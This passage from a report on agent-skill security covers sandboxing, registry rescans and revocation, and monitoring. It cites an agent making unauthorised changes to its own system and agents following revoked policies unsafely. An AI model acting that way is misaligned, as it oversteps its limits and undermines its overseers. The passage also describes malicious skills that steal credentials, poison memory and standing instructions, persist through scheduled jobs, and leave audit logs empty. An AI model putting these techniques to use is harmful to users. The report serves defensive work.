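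An administrator who relies on this sandbox should change two more defaults. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it, which always happens on Windows unless the user works inside a Linux environment. One setting makes Claude Code refuse to start instead. If the sandbox blocks a command, the agent may ask to retry it outside the sandbox, and another setting forbids this. Even with both changes, Anthropic considers the command sandbox insufficient by itself for fully unattended work and recommends putting the whole agent inside a boundary.

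### Limits that break useful skills

Tight limits stop some legitimate work. Docker, a common tool for running containers, doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox, and most database programs can't connect from inside it, even to an approved address. Anthropic lets users exempt particular commands, but an exempted command runs with the user's full access. Exempting a tool with many uses to finish one task may therefore undo most of the protection.

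It is usually better to allow the one extra folder or address that a skill needs. The log from the skill's test run shows what it used. A database skill may need a different arrangement, such as running the agent in a container with a copy of the database and no access to the live one. Someone has to do this work for each skill and repeat it when the skill changes, so a skill that saves an employee five minutes a month may not be worth installing.

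### Approval by habit

People who see the same prompt all day stop reading it, and Anthropic names this approval fatigue as one reason for sandboxing. A single approval can also cover far more than the user realises. Li and colleagues cite a December 2025 demonstration in which a skill ran real ransomware after the user had approved it once.

Fewer prompts should therefore make each one more useful. If the agent asked before moving each of the 120 invoices, the employee would soon approve everything. Inside the container, it can move them without asking. If five of the resulting bills have new bank details, the employee has only those five to check, preferably by phoning each supplier on a number already on file. OpenAI similarly aims to let its own developers move quickly on low-risk actions and to make higher-risk ones explicit.

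A second model can also handle some approvals. Codex has an optional reviewer that looks for attempts to send data out, search for credentials, weaken security or destroy things. It doesn't get tired, but it can misjudge an action. It also checks only actions that already need approval, so it doesn't check one that stays inside the sandbox, such as entering the wrong amount in the company's spreadsheet.

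### Skills that share one agent

Limits usually apply to a session or a project, not to each skill. Suppose the company adds a market research skill that needs the open web. If it runs in the same container as the invoice skill, that container holds private invoices and can contact any address. Either skill could then leak the invoices, even though each skill's access was reasonable when the company approved it.

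In Bhardwaj's model, a skill that hands work to another skill can pass on only the access it already has, so access can't grow along the chain. The model doesn't cover two skills installed side by side, a problem Bhardwaj leaves to future work.

A practical approach is to group skills into containers by the access they need. The invoice skill could share a container with an expenses skill, while a market research skill runs in another that holds no private files. An employee who uses both containers has to move files between them by hand, which is inconvenient but gives someone a chance to notice what is leaving.

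One skill can also affect other skills by changing the standing instructions that an agent reads at the start of each session. Li and colleagues point out that the effect can continue in sessions that never use the skill. Claude Code's sandbox stops commands from changing its settings and installed skills, and Codex protects its configuration folders. But Anthropic's list of protected files doesn't include CLAUDE.md, which holds a project's standing instructions, so a company should hash that file along with its approved skills.

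### Misuse of access a skill needs

A skill can do harm while staying within every limit set on it. The invoice skill has to create draft bills, so no permission setting can prevent it from creating a false one. Chen and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. Of the 1,427 skills they reviewed by hand, 907 used credentials as their documentation described and their work required. Reviewers couldn't tell such use from theft by the sandbox's records alone, so they had to compare each skill's behaviour with its stated purpose.

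Limits can still reduce the loss. The accounting service could cap the total value of drafts that one key can create in a day, and a different employee could approve any new supplier. If the cap is £5,000 and staff compare drafts with the original invoices every evening, a malicious version can add at most £5,000 of false bills to the queue before someone has a chance to see them. The right cap depends on the company's normal bills, since a cap that is too low would delay bills from honest suppliers.

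These measures work because a company can count money and files. But a skill that gives advice favoring its developer's interests needs hardly any access, and restricting that access further would not improve the advice.

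## Checking again after approval and withdrawing a skill

A reviewer may not learn that a skill is harmful until weeks after approving it. By then other people have installed it, so the reviewer needs to know when to check it again and how to stop the copies in use. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* compares this with banking, where a bank verifies a customer's identity when the account opens but still screens every later transfer.

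### What should prompt a new check

| Event | What to check |
|---|---|
| A file in the skill changes | The changed file, together with the files that use it |
| The skill gets a new owner | The new owner's identity and record, and their first release |
| Remote content changes | What the address now returns |
| A scanner gets a new rule or a new language model | Every listed skill, including older versions still in use |
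| A user reports a problem | The version that user had, which may not be the newest |
| The skill makes a connection that its documentation doesn't explain | The destination, the data sent and the request that led to it |

Comparing hashes reveals a changed file, but a change of owner is easier to miss. According to the ClawHub staff instructions reproduced in Tessl's *ClawHub Moderation*, a plugin transferred to another publisher keeps its statistics, releases and history. The new owner therefore inherits the previous owner's reputation. A registry should show the date of the transfer and treat the next release as if it were the first from an unknown publisher.

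Remote content needs a separate check because it can change while the skill's own files stay the same. Li and colleagues cite a scan of 142,836 published skills by the security company AIR. It found that 17,822 (12.5%), with 6.7 million installs in total, relied on at least one outside source of instructions that could change without notice. A registry could save a hash of what each address returns and compare it with a new one daily. However, ordinary documentation pages change often, so most alerts would be for harmless changes.

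A new scanner can give an unchanged skill a different verdict. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, tested six scanners with up to three language models. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect scanner. On the malicious skills from Liu and colleagues' study, which Yang's team had relabelled, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard scored 0.16 with one model and 0.79 with another. A registry that switches models should therefore rescan every skill it lists.

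Daily scans are most useful if the registry also updates its scanners and fetches remote content again. Repeating the same scan on the same files achieves much less, because a rule-based scanner that missed a malicious skill the first time will miss it again.

Unexplained network traffic is a good reason to investigate a skill but a poor reason to remove it. In a test for *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, an agent issued 144 commands while following the documentation of 39 real skills. Only two appeared there word for word, and 50 (34.7%) had a kind of effect that none of the documented code had. Li and colleagues expect traffic monitoring to raise false alarms for a similar reason, since skills don't have to declare which connections they need.

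The traffic record should come from outside the agent. Li and colleagues describe a test by the security company Mitiga in which a skill sent out a user's entire codebase and left the audit log empty. A network proxy that the agent can't alter would have been more likely to record the transfer.

Users can notice harm that no scanner looks for, such as biased advice. OpenClaw accepts reports from signed-in users about malicious listings, impersonation, misleading descriptions and suspicious installation instructions. It asks people to report security flaws in a skill's own code to the publisher instead. That is reasonable for a registry that doesn't maintain the skills, but an insecure skill may stay listed if the publisher ignores the report.

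### Which registries check again

OpenClaw made the most specific commitment in February 2026, when it announced daily VirusTotal rescans of skills on ClawHub. If a verdict changes to malicious, ClawHub blocks downloads of the skill. ClawHub has since added other scanners, but OpenClaw's security audit page doesn't specify how often they rescan skills. Staff can also order a rescan, and skill owners can request one if they think a verdict is wrong.

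Snyk says it scans skills.sh continuously and re-evaluates skills as its detection improves and new threats appear, but it doesn't say how often. An audit page such as skills.sh's *Security Audit* (2026) shows the date of the last analysis, in that case 16 June, but not the date of the next one. When a skill is judged malicious, Vercel hides it from searches, but people who follow an old link can still install it.

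OpenAI scans tools on publishers' servers daily, and Awesome Copilot's maintainers recheck each outside plugin after six months. According to Yang and colleagues, SkillsMP and skills.rest run no scanner, although SkillsMP indexes more than four million skill files.

A registry of ClawHub's size could afford to rescan every skill daily. Yang and colleagues collected 85,130 skills there, and at SkillLite's 27.4 seconds per skill, checking them all each day would take about 27 graphics processors running continuously. Most files don't change from one day to the next, so the registry could skip many of them. Finding enough people to read the new flags would probably be harder.

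### How to withdraw a skill

If a thief takes over the notes company's account and releases a version 1.3 of the formatter that steals passwords, the registry and the affected users could respond as follows.

1. **Stop new installs.** The registry blocks version 1.3 everywhere, including through direct links, and keeps a private copy as evidence. It can offer version 1.2 again if that version is clean.
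2. **Find related skills and copies.** It searches for the same files, text and network addresses, for other releases from the account, and for copies on other sites.
3. **Disable installed copies.** Agents refuse to load version 1.3, and administrators disconnect machines on which it may have run.
4. **Notify users.** The notice gives the affected version and dates, what the skill did, and what users must do themselves.
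5. **Replace exposed credentials.** Users cancel the old passwords and keys and create new ones from a clean computer, because the infected one could expose the replacements.
6. **Remove what the skill left behind.** Users check the agent's memory and settings, scheduled jobs, and any software the skill installed.

Step 2 matters because attackers often upload many malicious skills at a time, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports that ClawHub had removed one fake installation tool on 3 February, but that a variant under a slightly different name was still available and had nearly 100 installs.

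Searching one site may also miss most of the copies. *Beyond Takedown* (Bae and Yagemann, 2026) traced a campaign that republished altered packages for the programming language Go. A manual search of GitHub found 2,113 malicious repositories, and a scan of packages in Go's public mirror found 2,289 malicious versions. Only 390 cases appeared in both. Some of the difference was inevitable because the searches covered different periods and used different methods, but neither would have been enough alone.

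Notifying users is difficult if the registry can't identify them. Someone who copies a skill from a public repository may have no account with the registry that listed it. OpenClaw's moderation page describes emails to publishers about malicious versions, but no equivalent for people who installed them. It is often better for the agent program to give the warning, since it can check which skills are present and alert the user the next time it starts.

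Zenity Labs advises treating the agent and its computer as compromised if the malware ran, and replacing every credential it could reach unless the user can rule this out. Few users keep the logs needed to do so. Replacing credentials is much easier if the skill's access was already limited. If the invoice skill's container held no passwords and its accounting key lasted an hour, the user would have very little to replace.

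### What remains after the skill has gone

Deleting a skill's folder may leave its effects in place. Unit 42 found skills on ClawHub that created scheduled jobs that kept contacting the attacker after the user had removed the skill. *MalSkillBench* describes a skill that, after a single use, made every later agent session fetch and run the attacker's code at startup.

Changes to an agent's memory can be harder to recognise because they may be ordinary sentences. VirusTotal examined a skill that added text to two files OpenClaw reads in every session. The publisher called it a harmless demonstration, but VirusTotal warns that the text may remain after the user deletes the skill. *Weaponizing autonomy*, by the security company ThreatDown, therefore recommends inspecting memory files by hand after an incident.

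Li and colleagues suggest using hashes to detect unauthorised changes to memory and settings. This should work well for settings, which rarely change. Many agents write to their memory during normal use, so its hash would change all the time. Dated backups are more useful for memory, because someone can compare the version from before the skill was installed with the current one and read what is new.

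A clean-up can look complete while unwanted skills remain. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) reports an incident in which an agent made unauthorised changes to its own system without anyone attacking it. Eighteen hours later, a second agent responsible for oversight had removed an unwanted program, and the first agent had acknowledged a new rule against such changes. But 107 unwanted skill folders were still there, and the file that listed the 17 original skills was still corrupted. A full review found and repaired both problems only after three days. Comparing the machine with a list of approved files, rather than relying on the agent's assurance, would have revealed the extra folders much sooner.

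A withdrawn instruction can still reach an agent through other records. *OBLIVION* (2026) lists transcripts, cached files, memory entries and draft registry entries as places where an agent might recover a revoked skill. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested a related problem with revoked policies in agents' memory. In 62 runs, an agent followed a revoked policy, acted unsafely and wrote its decision in a journal. In 42 of those runs (67.7%), a second agent that was asked an ordinary question repeated the unsafe action without retrieving the policy itself.

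Filtering what the second agent read reduced this to 13 runs (21%). A control on the agent's tools made no statistically detectable difference. The controls that worked best acted before the agent read anything. These were policies rather than skills, so the rates may not carry over. Still, anyone cleaning up should search the notes and transcripts that other agents share, as well as the memory of the agent that used the skill.

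### Why delisting is not revocation

Delisting removes a skill from a registry, while revocation also stops installed copies from working. Li and colleagues explain that a skill is a folder the user copies, and the agent doesn't fetch it again from an official source at each use. The skill format defines no way for installed copies to receive notice that the registry has withdrawn the original. Anthropic's plugin system also uses local copies, which users refresh after a marketplace's maintainer changes the repository.

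ClawHub's staff have a "revoke-version" command that permanently removes one version from the registry and directs new users to a safe version if one exists. This is a good way to stop new installs, but the instructions don't describe any effect on copies that people already have. Despite its name, the command delists a version by the definition used here.

Removing a skill at its source doesn't remove the copies people have already made. Vercel and GitHub removed the altered Paperclip skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report, but TechRadar noted that earlier users still had to remove their copies themselves. TrojanPony's forks also remained after the attacker's account was gone. Zenity Labs warns that copied instructions may remain in other repositories and catalogues, where new users can find them.

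The best measurement of this problem comes from Go's public mirror, which keeps copies of packages so that developers can always rebuild the same program. Bae and Yagemann checked malicious packages whose GitHub source had disappeared and found that at least 99.4% were still available from the mirror. Skills have no single mirror like this, so the percentage probably doesn't apply to them. Still, the study shows that removing the source may achieve almost nothing if a widely used copy exists. Mirror operators can help, since the Go team dealt with 1,377 malicious versions after the researchers reported them.

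A revocation system could use the hashes that reviewers already record. The registry would publish a signed list of withdrawn versions, and each agent would check the list before loading a skill. A company can already block a skill on its own computers by deleting the skill's hash from its list of approved files, provided its agents refuse anything not on that list. A public list of withdrawn versions wouldn't protect agents that never check it, and it wouldn't match copies that differ by even one character.

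### An illustrative exposure calculation

In a hypothetical example, a malicious skill gets 500 installs a day, all on different computers, and nobody removes it voluntarily. The registry blocks new installs as soon as it detects the harm.

| Time to detection | Copies installed | Copies left after delisting | Copies left after revocation that reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten days | 5,000 | 5,000 | 500 |
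| Two days | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

Delisting a skill prevents 500 new installs a day but removes none of the existing copies. A registry that detects the skill after ten days and revokes installed copies leaves fewer active copies than one that detects it after two days and only delists it.

Early detection can still be better than revocation. If the skill steals passwords the first time it runs, up to 5,000 people may already have lost theirs, and disabling 4,500 copies won't undo the theft. Early detection would have limited the number of victims to 1,000. Revocation helps more with a skill that does harm continuously, such as one that copies every email to an outsider.

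Continuous harm can be measured in copy-days, where one copy-day is one copy active for one day. If the skill is detected after ten days, its 5,000 copies have been active for five days on average, which gives 25,000 copy-days. If it is detected after two days, 1,000 copies have been active for one day on average, which gives 1,000 copy-days. Detecting the skill five times as fast reduces the harm before detection by a factor of 25. If the registry then only delists the skill, 5,000 remaining copies add another 25,000 copy-days every five days.

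A twelve-hour delay between detection and removal, the upper limit in the Paperclip case, would add 250 copies to this total. The 90% is also an assumption, because nobody has published a comparable figure for skills.

### How to judge a registry's performance

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | From the harmful change to the first correct alert | It leaves out skills nobody has detected |
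| Time to withdrawal | From that alert until nobody can install the skill | Hiding a listing may count as removal although direct links still work |
| Share of installed copies disabled | Copies that stopped working, divided by all installed copies | The registry may count warnings sent instead |
| Share of updates rechecked | Updates checked before users receive them, divided by all updates | A very shallow check counts as much as a thorough one |
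| Wrongful removals | Harmless skills removed, divided by all removals | Some honest publishers never appeal |

None of the registries discussed here appears to publish any of these five figures regularly. OpenClaw comes closest. Its public dataset records ClawHub's verdict on each of more than 66,000 skill versions and the model that gave it. Researchers can use the dataset to compare scanners, but the verdicts don't show how long a malicious skill stayed available or how many copies remain in use.

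Outside investigators sometimes supply the missing dates. Zenity Labs' account implies that the Paperclip skills went undetected for about 22 days and were then withdrawn in less than 12 hours. Faster withdrawal would have made little difference, because nearly all the delay came before anyone reported the skills. One well-documented incident can't show whether 22 days is typical.

Snyk reports that its own scanner's most serious category of alert caught 90–100% of confirmed malicious skills and flagged none of the 100 most popular legitimate skills on skills.sh. *MalSkillBench*, however, measured 28.7% recall for Snyk's scanner on its own test set. Even if the 100 legitimate skills had been a random sample, finding no false alarms among them would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, which would mean 1,800 wrongly flagged skills across the 60,000 that Vercel mentions.

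### The costs of monitoring and withdrawal

Monitoring an agent means collecting information about its user. A record of network connections can reveal an employee's clients or medical searches, and a registry that records who installed each skill can show which companies use which tools. A company could record the time, destination and skill involved for each connection but not the content, and delete the records after 90 days. That would be enough to notice a connection to an unexplained address, but not to determine exactly what a skill had sent after a theft.

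*VirusTotal Inside the Agent Loop* (2026) describes an experimental plugin that makes a similar compromise. It watches the folders an OpenClaw agent uses and can quarantine files known to be malicious. By default, it sends only the hashes of instruction files, so their text stays on the user's computer, and it uploads PDFs or office documents only with the user's permission. A hash lookup protects privacy well, but it can only identify files already in VirusTotal's records.

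A central off-switch has more serious risks. Whoever controls it could disable a competitor's skill, and an attacker who gained access could turn off a company's security tools. Honest mistakes could also affect many people at once. If a new detection rule wrongly flagged one harmless skill in a thousand, a registry of 85,000 skills would withdraw about 85 harmless ones and interrupt their users' work.

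The switch should therefore be able to block a specific hash but not install or run anything. In an emergency, one person could block a skill for a day, but extending the block would need a second person's approval. The registry should publish the reason for each decision, and companies should be able to override the decision on their own machines. ClawHub's staff instructions already require a reason and confirmation before such actions. However, banning a publisher hides every skill it owns. In the notes company's case, a ban would punish the victim of the theft along with the thief, although staff can restore the skills when they lift the ban.

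With current scanners, automatic removal would wrongly remove many skills. Yang and colleagues found that SkillSpector recommended against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills for which they had its results. Even the best scanner used by any registry in their study flagged 17.8% of harmless test skills. ClawHub's staff instructions are packaged as a skill, which Tessl lists with a "High" risk rating from Snyk. That rating is a fair warning because the skill can be used to ban people, but it wouldn't justify removing the skill.

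Human decisions can be wrong too. Yang and colleagues re-examined the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed as malicious. They agreed about only 95, classed 34 as benign, and excluded 28 as merely risky or unclear. Some of the 34 may well have deserved removal, because Liu and colleagues had sandbox logs and a skill may look harmless once its server has gone offline. But two careful teams disagreed about more than a third of the cases, which is a strong reason to let publishers respond.

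OpenClaw acknowledges that "a signal does not prove abuse by itself", though it doesn't promise a warning before acting on obvious abuse. Publishers can download the scan results for a blocked version, upload a corrected one, request a rescan or appeal. Banned publishers have a separate form. OpenClaw's guidance on appeals sets no deadline for a decision.

A rescan with the same scanner will often repeat the same mistake, so someone who didn't make the original decision should handle the appeal. The skill should stay blocked during the appeal if there is good evidence of theft. If a language model flagged the skill and there is no other evidence, a warning is usually enough until a person has reviewed it. A registry that reverses a removal should also re-enable the installed copies and tell the users it warned about the reversal. Otherwise, an honest publisher may lose most of their users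 even after a successful appeal.
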